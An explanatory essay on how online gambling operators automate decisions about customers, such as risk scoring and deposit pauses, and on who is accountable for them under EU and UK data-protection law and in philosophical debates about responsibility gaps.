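# Accountability and oversight when automated systems move from advising to deciding: the case of online gambling

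## How online gambling operators make decisions about their customers

Online gambling means betting, playing casino games or buying lottery tickets over the internet, nearly always through an account with a licensed company. Every deposit, bet and withdrawal passes through that account, so the company has a detailed record of each customer's play. It uses this record and software to decide who may open an account, what to offer customers, when to warn them and when to shut them out. Some of this is decision support, where the software gives a score, an alert or a recommendation and an employee decides the case. Other decisions are autonomous, meaning that they take effect without a person having decided that particular case. As companies leave more of these decisions to software, it becomes less clear who should be held accountable for a bad one.

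Australians spent an estimated $12.45 billion on online gambling in 2024, according to *AI and interactive gambling* (2026), a report by the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), which regulates online gambling under federal law. UNSW's *Lancet Public Health Commission on gambling* (2024) estimates that gambling disorder, a condition in which people keep gambling despite serious damage to their lives, could affect 15.8% of adults who use online casino or slot products and 8.9% of those who use sports betting products.

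Six parties are involved in these decisions. The operator is the company that holds the licence to offer gambling. A supplier provides the operator with software, such as a model that detects signs of harm. The operator's compliance staff review alerts, contact customers and keep records. Senior managers choose which software to buy, how sensitive to make it and how many people to employ to check it. The regulator sets the licence conditions and can fine the operator or withdraw its licence. The player, or customer, supplies the money and the data, and bears the loss when a decision goes wrong.

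### From registration to withdrawal

When a customer opens an account to bet on football, the operator must first decide whether to accept her. Software examines her identity document and compares biometric data, such as an image of her face, to catch false and duplicate accounts. In Great Britain, the Gambling Commission's *Remote customer interaction* requires operators to monitor customers for signs of harm from when they open an account.

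The operator then sets the odds on the customer's bet, using models to estimate the probability of each result and adding a margin. ACMA notes that these tools use real-time data on injuries, weather and other customers' bets to update the odds almost instantly, with minimal human input. The operator also decides how large a stake to accept. A bookmaker may cap the stakes of a customer who wins too often, to protect its margin. It may also impose a temporary limit while it checks a new account. The Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022) includes this step among early protective measures.

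Each time a customer logs in, a recommendation engine chooses which bets and games to show them. Promotions are also tailored. Tabcorp, Australia's second-largest online betting company, has a tool that selects offers in its app for every customer every day, based on the customer's behaviour and interests and the time of year. Online casinos can also tailor the size of the bet. In *AI and Player Risk Identification and Response*, a study for the Massachusetts gambling regulator, industry specialists described systems that select the coin size on a slot game and suggest how much to deposit (Ghaharian, Soligo and Bischoff, 2025).

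While a customer plays, fraud software looks for stolen cards, money laundering and bonus abuse, and harm-detection software looks for signs that her gambling is getting out of control. When she asks for her winnings, the operator decides whether to pay at once or hold the money for checks, since a rapid withdrawal can itself raise a fraud alert. If either system has flagged her, the operator may stop sending her offers, limit her deposits, suspend the account or close it. Bookmakers also limit skilled bettors to protect themselves, and a customer may find it hard to tell such a limit from one meant to protect her from harm.

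### Markers, scores, thresholds and interventions

Harm detection begins with markers of harm, which are recorded behaviours associated with gambling harm. British operators must use at least seven groups of these markers. The examples below come from the Gambling Commission's guidance.

| Group of indicators | Examples |
|---|---|
| Customer spend | Large deposits; high spending compared with other customers |
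| Patterns of spend | Escalating deposits; binges; large amounts on payday |
| Time spent gambling | Lengthening sessions; play overnight |
| Gambling behaviour | Chasing losses (betting to win back lost money); erratic betting |
| Customer-led contact | Angry messages; requests for bonuses after losses |
| Use of gambling management tools | Repeated time-outs; deposit limits too high to mean anything |
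| Account indicators | Failed deposits; several payment methods; winnings left in the account |

*Online gambling*, a European standard approved by the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) in October 2025, covers much of the same ground. It lists nine markers that could predict risky gambling: stakes, speed of play, deposits, cancelled withdrawals, contact from the player, gambling time, choice of products, use of safer-gambling tools, and losses. The standard is voluntary, and the operators' trade body, the European Gaming and Betting Association, first proposed it, as Gaming Intelligence reported in *New standard identifies nine core markers that could predict risky gambling behaviour*. It defines some of the raw measurements exactly. For instance, a session ends when the player goes five minutes without betting.

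Under the standard, an operator should compare each marker with the player's own past and with the rest of its customers. A fivefold increase in a player's deposits to £500 a week may be a sign of lost control, even if that amount is routine for other customers.

Some markers have stronger research support than others. Ghaharian and colleagues reviewed 68 studies and found 65 distinct markers. Those about payments, such as the number and size of deposits, had the best support. Contact from the customer and use of safer-gambling tools had little support, although British operators must monitor both. This may be due more to the data available to researchers than to the markers themselves, because academics seldom see an operator's chat logs.

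A model combines the markers into a risk score, a numerical estimate of whether a customer is being harmed or is likely to be. For example, an operator might give one point for a failed deposit, two for play after midnight and three for a week in which deposits double, then add two more when late play and rising deposits occur together. A customer who does all of these things scores eight. The extra two points account for how markers interact, which CEN wants any model to do.

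The alternative is machine learning. A developer collects the records of past customers, along with evidence of which ones came to harm, such as questionnaire answers or an expert's judgement of their play. An algorithm finds the weighting of markers that best separates the customers who were harmed from those who weren't, and the operator applies it to current customers. Mindway AI, a supplier to Tabcorp, trains its GameScanner product on the assessments of human experts and claims that it detects at least 87% of the cases those experts would identify. This figure measures agreement with experts, which is not quite the same as finding people who are being harmed.

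Someone must set the threshold score above which the operator flags a customer or intervenes. Lowering the threshold identifies more people in trouble, but also more people who are rich or have just had a pay rise. CEN accepts that any limit will produce such false positives, and it leaves the choice of threshold to the operator. The British regulator largely does the same. Its strictest duties apply when a customer shows "strong indicators of harm", which the operator's own processes define.

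Operators have not always used this freedom well. Many relied mainly or solely on deposit or loss thresholds. The Gambling Commission found that operators often set these thresholds far above what most people can spend on leisure, so customers lost more than they could afford before anyone noticed. As a partial check, British operators must compare the number of customers they contact with the published rate of problem gambling for that type of gambling, and should contact at least that proportion.

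An intervention is anything the operator does to the customer because of the flag. The Gambling Commission describes a series of increasingly strong interventions. The operator can start with pop-up messages, emails and information about spending, then phone the customer and reduce direct marketing, and then require the customer to set a spending limit. Stronger interventions are to impose the limit or a time-out itself and stop all bonuses, and the strongest is to end the relationship. Operators do not have to follow this order. If a customer shows serious signs of harm just after registering, the operator should respond strongly and immediately.

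### Which decisions operators have automated

The Australian Communications and Media Authority groups licensed betting companies' uses of AI into four categories: predicting sporting results and setting odds; personalising apps and promotions; creating advertising, games and features such as chatbots; and detecting harmful or fraudulent behaviour. Odds-setting and detection rely on predictive AI, which finds patterns in past data. Chatbots and advertisements rely on generative AI, which produces text, images or video, and personalisation uses both.

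ACMA also discusses agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions on their own. In its example, a system monitors users' behaviour to identify a target audience, then generates a personalised promotion for them. No employee has to choose the customers or approve the wording. The specialists who spoke to Ghaharian and colleagues in 2025 expected agents to go further by checking which players qualify for an offer, writing and sending it, and holding safer-gambling conversations with players.

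It is hard to establish how much of this already happens. ACMA drew on company announcements, investor presentations, interviews with executives, journalism and academic work. It warns that some commentary is speculative and that some companies are reluctant to disclose what they do. The account of Tabcorp's daily offers, for example, comes from Databricks, which supplied the data system and has an interest in describing it as a success. Sportsbet, Australia's largest online bookmaker, is also describing its own product when it says that its chatbot completely resolves more than a third of customers' chat enquiries.

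*The State of AI in Gaming 2026* (2026), from the International Gaming Institute at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, surveyed 83 gambling companies between December 2025 and March 2026. Of those that described their technology, 60.5% used predictive AI and 32.1% used AI agents or reasoning systems. Risk and compliance, which includes harm detection, had the least AI activity of the five business areas in the survey. These results are limited evidence about online operators, because only 39 of the companies were operators and only 11 of those were mainly online. They also don't show whether AI makes the decisions, since the questions were about the tools a company uses, and a company can use predictive AI every day while leaving each decision to its staff.

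Operators appear most willing to let software act alone when each decision is small and there are many to make, as with odds, game recommendations, daily offers and routine enquiries. They are warier of letting it handle conversations with customers in trouble. In a survey published by SBC News, customer support and compliance leaders expressed strong confidence in AI for simple support tasks but low trust in it for contacts about responsible gambling or with VIPs, the high-spending customers who get special treatment from operators.

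In Britain, though, operators have a legal duty to automate some protective decisions. The Gambling Commission requires automated processes that act on strong indicators of harm, because staff cannot monitor many thousands of customers themselves, especially overnight, when the customers at highest risk are much more likely to be playing. A person must review how the process operated in each customer's case, and the customer must have the chance to contest the decision. An operator that breaches these conditions risks a fine, the loss of its licence or prosecution.

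### The same data can protect a customer or sell to them

A run of losses followed by a burst of deposits is a marker of harm, but also a sign that a customer is in the mood to spend. Greo Evidence Insights, in *Leveraging AI to protect people who gamble*, points out that a system monitoring such behaviour can prompt the customer to take a break or offer her a limited-time promotion for placing another bet soon. The system's response depends on the goal the operator has set for it.

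One industry participant in the study by Ghaharian and colleagues described the commercial aim frankly: "What is the sweet spot of deposit value that keeps the player depositing?" A system with this aim can cause harm even if nobody intends it. If a model is built to find the offers that raise spending most, and people with a gambling problem respond most strongly to offers, the model will learn to send offers to those people. It can do this from patterns of play alone, without a data field for addiction. One participant suggested adding a second model to block any offer likely to produce compulsive patterns of play. This would presumably reduce the operator's revenue.

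The share of revenue that comes from customers with gambling problems depends on how those problems are defined. The World Health Organization's *Gambling* (2024) estimates that people gambling at harmful levels account for around 60% of losses. In one study covered by the systematic review *Gambling consumption and harm*, which used a narrower definition, people experiencing problem gambling made up 2.8% of gamblers and accounted for 18.8% of spending. Neither figure is specific to online gambling, and the 60% is better read as an indication of scale than as a measurement of any one operator's revenue. Even the lower figure would give an operator a financial reason to be slow to identify these customers.

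Online gambling spending is concentrated among a small share of customers. Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths studied 926,086 online casino players in six countries and found that in the United States the top 20% placed 95% of the total amount bet, as Rose (2026) reports in *New Study*. But heavy bettors do not necessarily have a gambling problem. In the study that produced the 18.8% figure, the top 4.2% of spenders accounted for half of all spending, and 29% of them were experiencing problem gambling. Fewer than half of the people with gambling problems were in that top group, so an operator that looked only at its biggest spenders would miss most people with gambling problems, and most of the customers it flagged would not have one.

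British rules address the conflict by requiring operators to limit marketing when their data shows signs of harm. Once a customer shows strong indicators of harm, the operator must stop marketing to her and prevent her from taking up new bonuses. The Gambling Commission gives the example of an operator that kept offering bonuses to a customer who had mentioned a recent bereavement and a struggle with gambling. When the indicators are weaker, the operator has to reduce marketing only "where appropriate". The operator decides which indicators count as strong, and it stands to lose revenue when it restricts marketing.

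## Where decision support ends and autonomous decision begins

When a customer who normally deposits £50 a week pays in £600 over three nights, an operator may pause her deposits. Software will have played some part in that decision, from listing her payments on a screen to blocking the next one. The software provided decision support if an employee decided to pause her deposits, and made an autonomous decision if nobody decided her particular case.

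A manager who orders the system to pause every account with a score above 80 has set a policy but has not decided whether to pause any particular customer's account. An employee who looks at a pause the next morning is reviewing a decision that has already taken effect. Even a one-line rule that blocks deposits above £500 a week makes autonomous decisions, just as a machine-learning model can.

### Levels of automation

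Engineers had to divide work between people and computers long before online gambling existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote vehicles under the sea, and they graded automation on a scale of ten levels. Later researchers usually give the scale in roughly this form:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
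| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer itself decides to |
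| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

Levels up to 5 are decision support because nothing happens unless a person agrees. From level 7 the decisions are autonomous. At level 6, the decision is autonomous if the time runs out before anyone opens the alert, but if an employee reads the proposed pause and lets it go ahead, a person has decided the case.

The scale hardly distinguishes an employee who reads through a customer's payment history from one who sees only that the customer has a risk score of 87, because neither has received a suggestion about what to do. Yet the second employee depends on a system's interpretation of the customer's behaviour. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a model that can show this difference by dividing a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying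 the action out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. A harm-detection system might record every deposit and calculate a score by itself, leave the choice of action to an employee, and then block payments as soon as she clicks a button.

Mistakes can arise in any of the four functions. The data may leave out a payment method, or the model may give too much weight to play at night. The employee may choose a pause when a phone call would have been enough, and the software may then block the wrong account.

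### Five ways to pause a customer's deposits

The customer who deposited £600 may be chasing losses, in which case the operator should act quickly and would be wrong to leave her alone. But she may have moved her usual betting from a rival bookmaker, in which case a pause would be a mistake. Who could prevent either mistake depends on how the operator divides the work between the automated system and its staff.

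In Arrangement A, the software gives staff only raw data on deposits, bets and session times. An employee works out what the data mean and pauses the account by hand. She could prevent a wrong pause by phoning the customer and asking about the money. The more likely mistake is that no one looks at this customer, because a small team can't read the records of many thousands of people. Only a manager could prevent that, by hiring more staff or buying software to help them.

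In arrangement B, staff see a score. An employee can still prevent a wrong pause if she has time to open the records behind it, but from the score alone she can't tell someone who is chasing losses from someone who has switched bookmakers. The supplier that trained the model and the manager who set the threshold can now also prevent mistakes. If staff open only the accounts above the threshold, the decision to do nothing about customers below it is already autonomous, and only the supplier and the manager could prevent a missed case.

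Arrangement C adds a recommendation, such as a 72-hour pause, which the employee confirms or rejects. This is level 5 on the scale. She is the last person who can stop a wrong pause before it reaches the customer, but to do so she has to disagree with a specific proposal. Waiting for her also delays pauses that are needed. If the alert comes at two in the morning and the compliance team starts work at nine, a customer who is chasing losses can go on depositing for seven hours, which the manager could have prevented by staffing the night shift.

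Under arrangement D the system pauses the deposits and informs staff, who may lift the pause (level 7). The customer who is chasing losses at two in the morning now has to stop within seconds. But if the pause is wrong, staff can only shorten it. To prevent it, the supplier would have had to test the model better, or the operator's managers would have had to raise the threshold or choose a milder automatic response. The customer can explain where the £600 came from only after the system has refused her payment. The British rule described earlier, which requires operators to act automatically on strong indicators of harm and a person to review each customer's case, comes close to arrangement D.

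Arrangement E is the same except that no employee routinely checks the system's decisions (levels 8 to 10). The supplier and the managers had the same chance to prevent a wrong pause beforehand, but once imposed, it lasts until it expires or the customer complains. A customer whom the model has missed is worse off still, because she doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

### The European Union's test

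European lawmakers drew a line between human and automated decisions well before online gambling became common. A French law of January 1978 prevented courts from judging a person's behaviour solely by automated processing (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). An EU directive of 1995 extended the idea to other decisions. The current rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them.

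The rule therefore applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and its effect is legal or similarly significant. Such a decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the customer, EU or national law authorises it, or the customer has explicitly consented. Even then the operator must provide safeguards, such as a way for the customer to contest the decision.

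Whether Article 22 applies depends largely on the word "solely". Rijo notes that guidelines the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 require human involvement to be meaningful and "not a token review". If an employee approves every recommendation without considering it, the decision still counts as solely automated. Arrangement C can therefore be automated decision-making in law even if it is called decision support.

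The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had its first opportunity to interpret Article 22 in 2023, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out. The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, known as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered a trade secret. It said that it only sent information to its business partners, who made the actual decisions.

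In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a third party "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", and the CJEU concluded that the score played a determining role. The CJEU was also concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because the agency would not have to explain the score and the bank generally lacked the information to do so.

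A gambling operator that buys risk scores from a supplier is in a similar position to the banks. If its staff pause deposits nearly every time a score passes 80, the score may already be the decision, even in arrangement B, where the software recommends nothing. However, SCHUFA was a "controller", meaning a company that determines why and how it uses personal data, and it sent its scores to other controllers. If a gambling supplier instead processes data only on the operator's instructions, Article 22 would probably apply to the operator alone. Under the ruling, following a score in almost all cases is enough, but the judges gave no minimum figure, so it is unclear whether following it in 80% of cases would be.

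It is also uncertain whether a pause on deposits affects a customer significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. For many people, a 24-hour pause means missing an evening's entertainment. Closing an account or withholding winnings is more likely to qualify. Ganado's *AI in the iGaming industry*, a law firm's note for operators, describes Article 22 as particularly relevant when software blocks or closes accounts or refuses withdrawals. It advises operators to have trained staff review significant interventions and overrule them where appropriate.

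A recent case against Uber suggests that even a temporary restriction can count as an automated decision. The Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The software temporarily suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and the authority found that it permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low.

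Uber's defence was close to an argument for arrangement D. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without human review, according to a news report carried by Euronext. It also denied ever having automated permanent removals. The Dutch authority nevertheless treated the temporary suspensions as automated decisions in their own right because no human intervened at all, according to *Automated decisions* by the French regulator CNIL. Uber has appealed and says it discontinued the policies years ago, as reported in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026). If the decision stands, reviewing a suspension afterwards won't be enough to keep it outside Article 22. That wouldn't settle the question for gambling, though, because suspended drivers lost income and most gamblers don't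 bet for a living.

### The British test

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which covers automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This writes into law a standard that EU authorities had set out in guidelines.

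The new law has a bigger effect on what happens once a decision counts as automated. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, describes the change as "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance and sets expectations*). A British operator may generally make significant automated decisions if it provides the safeguards. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, including health data. These limits could affect harm detection, because a score that estimates whether a customer has gambling disorder might count as health data.

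The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), explains how the regulator would apply the new test. The guidance has been in draft since March 2026. The regulator had planned to finish it in the summer, according to Hogan Lovells (2026), but in November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on the subject as forthcoming.

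Under the draft, a person is meaningfully involved if she reviews the decision while she can still affect the outcome, has the authority to change it, understands the system's logic and limitations, and considers the relevant data. She must review every decision before the operator applies it to the customer. Spot checks don't qualify because they leave some decisions unreviewed. Designing the system doesn't qualify either, because it happens before there is a decision to review.

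Two of the draft's examples closely resemble the arrangements above. In the first, which is like arrangement B, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and a manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO considers this meaningful involvement. In the second, a bank's system decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO considers this solely automated. Arrangement D would also count as solely automated, even if staff looked at every pause the next day, because the pause would already have taken effect.

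The table applies both tests to arrangements B to E, on the assumption that the pause affects the customer significantly.

| Arrangement | EU test, after SCHUFA | British test, under the draft guidance |
|---|---|---|
| B: staff see a score | Not solely automated if staff weigh the case; the score may itself be the decision if they nearly always follow it | Not solely automated if staff examine the relevant data and can depart from the score |
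| C: system recommends, staff confirm | Not solely automated if the check is real; solely automated if staff approve by routine | As in the EU, and staff must make a real check in every case |
| D: system acts, staff may reverse | Solely automated | Solely automated, because review comes too late |
| E: system acts, nobody looks | Solely automated | Solely automated |

The ICO would exclude some simple rules from the legal category of automated decisions. If software rejects payment cards that a business has chosen not to accept, a person made the decision and the software only applied it. A system makes its own decision when it evaluates personal information. An operator that blocks all deposits above £500 a week might therefore fall outside the legal category, while one that pauses accounts according to a risk score would fall within it. Both block customers without a person deciding each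 case, so the legal category is narrower than that of autonomous decisions.

A decision can be significant for one customer and not for another. The ICO says that an automatic freeze on a bank account can be significant because it affects the person's finances, but that a video service's recommendations usually aren't. Choosing which slot game to show a customer looks more like the video service. However, the draft also treats manipulation as a possible significant effect, and gives the example of a children's game that profiles players and targets them with rewards to keep them playing. A bonus aimed at a customer who is chasing losses could raise the same concern, although the draft doesn't discuss gambling bonuses. If an organisation can't confidently separate the people who would be significantly affected from the rest, the ICO wants it to apply the safeguards to all of them.

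### How a system can become the decider without new code

Both legal tests depend on what staff do with the system's output, which can change while the software stays the same. Suppose an operator using arrangement C has five reviewers who each spend seven hours a day on alerts, a total of 2,100 minutes. If the system produces 100 alerts a day, they can spend 21 minutes on each, which is long enough to read a customer's recent messages and phone her. The operator then takes over a competitor, and alerts rise to 2,100 a day, leaving one minute for each. The reviewers can no longer find out that a customer has just switched bookmakers, so they have little basis for rejecting any recommendation.

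Suppose the system carries out any recommendation that staff haven't reviewed by the end of the day, which is level 6 on the Sheridan and Verplank scale. If reviewers spend five minutes on each case, they can review all 100 alerts in the first situation but only 420 of the 2,100 in the second. The other 1,680 pauses, or 80%, take effect without human review.

Staff can also stop disagreeing with a system when they have plenty of time to check its recommendations. A reviewer who has confirmed hundreds of sound recommendations in a row may start to confirm them without reading the file. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough independent checking. There are signs of this problem in recruitment, where the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) spoke to more than 30 employers and found that they often relied solely on automated tools without effective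 human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*. A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) also mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Neither finding is about gambling, but a compliance team with a long queue of alerts could have the same problem.

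Staff may rarely reject a system's recommendations because the recommendations are usually right, so a low rejection rate doesn't prove that the system has taken over the decisions. For example, two operators might both have staff who reject 10 out of 1,000 recommendations. At the first, the system made 10 mistakes and staff caught them all. At the second, it made 100 and staff caught 10, so 90 customers received the wrong treatment. Both operators have a 1% rejection rate, so finding out whether reviewers reliably prevent mistakes requires knowing how many of the accepted recommendations were wrong.

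The SCHUFA ruling supports the idea that a system's role can change even if its algorithm does not. The score counted as a decision because the banks relied on it so heavily. A company could therefore sell the same score to two gambling operators, and it could count as a decision at one and as advice at the other. The supplier may not be able to tell which is which unless its contracts require operators to report how they use the score.

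### Whether formal authority is enough

One could avoid these difficulties by treating whoever has the authority to say yes or no as the decider, however they use that authority. SCHUFA took roughly this position when it said that its partners made the actual decisions. The view has advantages. An operator's written procedures show who may lift a pause, whereas an outsider can't easily tell how carefully a reviewer thought about it. Companies would also know in advance which rules applied to them, and their legal position wouldn't change because their reviewers were busy one month. People treat authority as decisive elsewhere, too. A government minister who signs a letter that officials drafted has made a decision, and can't escape criticism by saying she didn't read it.

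But this view barely distinguishes between the five arrangements. In arrangement C, staff have the same authority whether they have 21 minutes for each case or one. They also have authority in D, since they may lift the pause, and even in E a senior manager could order the system to be switched off. If authority were enough, an operator could avoid Article 22 by giving one employee the power to reverse any pause but never the time to use it. The CJEU raised a similar concern when it warned that treating the score as mere preparation for someone else's decision would risk circumventing the rule.

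The example of the minister is about who should answer for the letter, which is a separate question from whether anyone considered its contents. A minister may rightly take the blame for a letter that nobody read closely. Similarly, an operator's procedures may name a reviewer as the decision-maker even though the system decides nearly every case.

A reviewer still needs the authority to change a decision, because careful review can't prevent a mistake without it. She may realise that the customer with the £600 has only switched bookmakers, but have no power to reject the pause. The ICO therefore includes this authority among its criteria, alongside training and attention to the relevant data. It also tells organisations to record what the reviewer did in each case, since a job description can't show this.

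## Whether an autonomous decision can leave nobody responsible

A minister can answer for a letter she never read, because answering for letters is part of her job. It is less obvious who should answer for a decision that no person considered. If a harm-detection system fails to flag a customer who then gambles away her savings, the supplier may truthfully say that it didn't choose the threshold, the manager that she had never heard of the customer, and the compliance employee that he received no alert. Some philosophers conclude that cases like this contain a responsibility gap, meaning a system has caused harm and it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

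### What "responsible" can mean

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a sea captain to show how many meanings "responsible" has. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety, but he got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. He insisted that the winter storms were responsible. Doctors found him sane, and so responsible for his actions, and a court held him responsible for his negligence. Karin Boxer, in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*, sorts these uses into role, causal, capacity and liability responsibility, and divides liability into legal and moral.

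Causal responsibility only means having brought something about, so storms and software can have it. If a computer fault stops deposit records from reaching a model, and the model misses an alert as a result, the fault is causally responsible. Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position, usually ones that require care over a long period. An operator's head of safer gambling is responsible for protecting customers even in a month when nothing goes wrong.

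A person is morally responsible for a harm if she deserves blame for it. For example, a marketing manager deserves blame for the harm that results if he sends a bonus to a customer he knows is in trouble. A person or company is legally responsible if a court or regulator can impose a penalty on them or order them to pay compensation. An operator may have to pay a fine for breaching its licence even if no single employee deserves much blame. Capacity responsibility is the ability to understand reasons and act on them, which a person needs before anyone can blame her.

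The debate about responsibility gaps is mainly about whether anyone is morally responsible when software causes harm. Legal liability can exist without moral responsibility.

### Matthias's argument

In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) starts from the way people usually divide responsibility for a machine between its user and its manufacturer. Someone who uses a candle properly and still burns down her house is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. The user knows what candles normally do, which gives her control over what happens.

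Machines that learn while in use upset this division. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The argument can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

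1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she could foresee and control it.
2. Nobody can foresee or control the individual outputs of a learning system.
3. The system itself cannot be responsible.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for the harm that those outputs cause.

Matthias largely took the third premise for granted. Robert Sparrow gave it more attention in a 2007 paper on autonomous weapons. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, summarise his view that such robots would be independent enough for people to disown what they do, but too unlike people to be meaningfully blamed. Sparrow concluded that using them would be wrong, because someone must be responsible for deaths in war. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines and wanted moral practice and the law to change instead.

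Some gambling software doesn't fit the argument at all. If an operator adds up points for failed deposits and late-night play, a manager can work out any customer's score by hand. A machine-learning model that the supplier trains once and then leaves unchanged fits better, since nobody can tell from its internal numbers why it produced a given result, although the supplier can still test it. The closest fit is a recommendation engine that keeps learning from customers' responses. Matthias points out that a system learning by trial and error has to make errors. To find out which bonuses raise spending, the engine must test them on customers, some of whom may be trying to stop gambling.

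### Foresight and control

Suppose a supplier's tests show that its model misses 200 of every 1,000 customers who are being harmed at a threshold of 70, and 350 at a threshold of 80. A manager who chooses 80 doesn't know which 150 additional people will go unflagged, but she can foresee roughly how many there will be, and she could have chosen a lower threshold. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017) similarly argues that programmers control when and how a weapon learns and can predict its behaviour in general, and that this is enough to make them responsible.

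Matthias anticipated this reply. He wrote that even if 97% of lifts run almost perfectly, this doesn't rule out error and so doesn't help settle who is responsible. His standard for foresight is too high. A builder who leaves out the fire doors doesn't know who will be in the building when it burns, but people would still blame him for the deaths.

In the debate over autonomous weapons, some philosophers argue that a commander controls whether a weapon does harm if she can choose whether to deploy it, even though she doesn't pick its targets. A gambling operator's managers usually have more control than such a commander. They set the threshold, decide which customers and products the system covers, choose how often someone checks the results, and can change all of this at short notice. Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling its lifts without proper warnings,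 but says there may have been no safer system to sell. Gambling operators do have safer options, such as a lower threshold, a fixed deposit limit or a larger compliance team, though each costs money.

This arguably makes the manager responsible only for taking a risk, not for what happened to a particular customer. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, largely accept the distinction but deny that it leaves a responsibility gap. In their view, a harm is either blameless or the indirect fault of designers, manufacturers, regulators or others who shaped the machine. They think the important question is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. Managers' blame is usually indirect as well, since they seldom deal with customers in person.

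Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks when a responsibility gap is supposed to arise. He imagines an engineer who builds a self-driving vehicle and sends it out without trying to identify or reduce the risks, and it injures bystanders. She couldn't have predicted what it would do, but she is plainly to blame because she was careless. Defenders of the gap must therefore either excuse carelessness, which is implausible, or explain what kind of careful conduct would be blameless with an autonomous system but blameworthy with an ordinary machine. Königs doesn't rule out such cases, but he thinks nobody has described them clearly.

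Königs also argues that any remaining gaps would do little damage. Careless people would still face blame and punishment, so they would have a reason to take care, and it may be fair to make someone pay compensation even if she wasn't at fault. Marc Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), replies that a gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. The disagreement is partly about words. Königs notes that if a gap is by definition a situation where someone ought to be responsible and nobody is, his claim would be that there are no gaps.

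A more serious difficulty is that "careful" has no settled meaning for these systems. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare autonomous systems to bridges. Society accepts that a bridge may collapse without anyone being to blame if the engineers took all reasonable precautions and made the risk as low as was technologically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) object in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that engineers have agreed standards for bridges, but what counts as reasonable care for AI is disputed.

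This criticism applies strongly to gambling. British operators must compare the number of customers they contact with the rate of problem gambling, but they choose their own thresholds. No rule described so far limits the share of harmed customers that a model may miss. An operator whose model misses 35% of them can claim to have been careful, and that claim is hard to disprove. A regulator could narrow the gap by setting such a limit, without any change to the software.

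### Answering for harm without being at fault

The first premise, that responsibility requires foresight and control, is plausible if responsibility means blame. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Maximilian Kiener defends a less demanding kind of responsibility, which he calls strict moral answerability. A person is answerable in this sense if she caused a harm she had a duty to guard against, even if she did everything she should have.

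Kiener's example is a lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous of him to say that the accident had nothing to do with him. The parents are entitled to hear what happened, what precautions he took and that he takes their loss seriously. Kiener argues that when an autonomous lorry kills someone, many people are in the driver's position, including the software engineers, testers and designers of the controls. The problem then is that too many people are responsible, and each can refer the family to someone else.

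On this view, a customer who lost her savings could demand an explanation from the operator even if its model met every standard. That right would be useful, since companies may otherwise refuse, as SCHUFA did when a woman asked how it had weighed the factors in her credit score. Still, an explanation won't return the customer's money. The operator might also argue that it didn't cause the loss but only failed to prevent it. That defence is weaker for a bookmaker than for a bystander, because the bookmaker accepted each deposit and took the other side of each bet.

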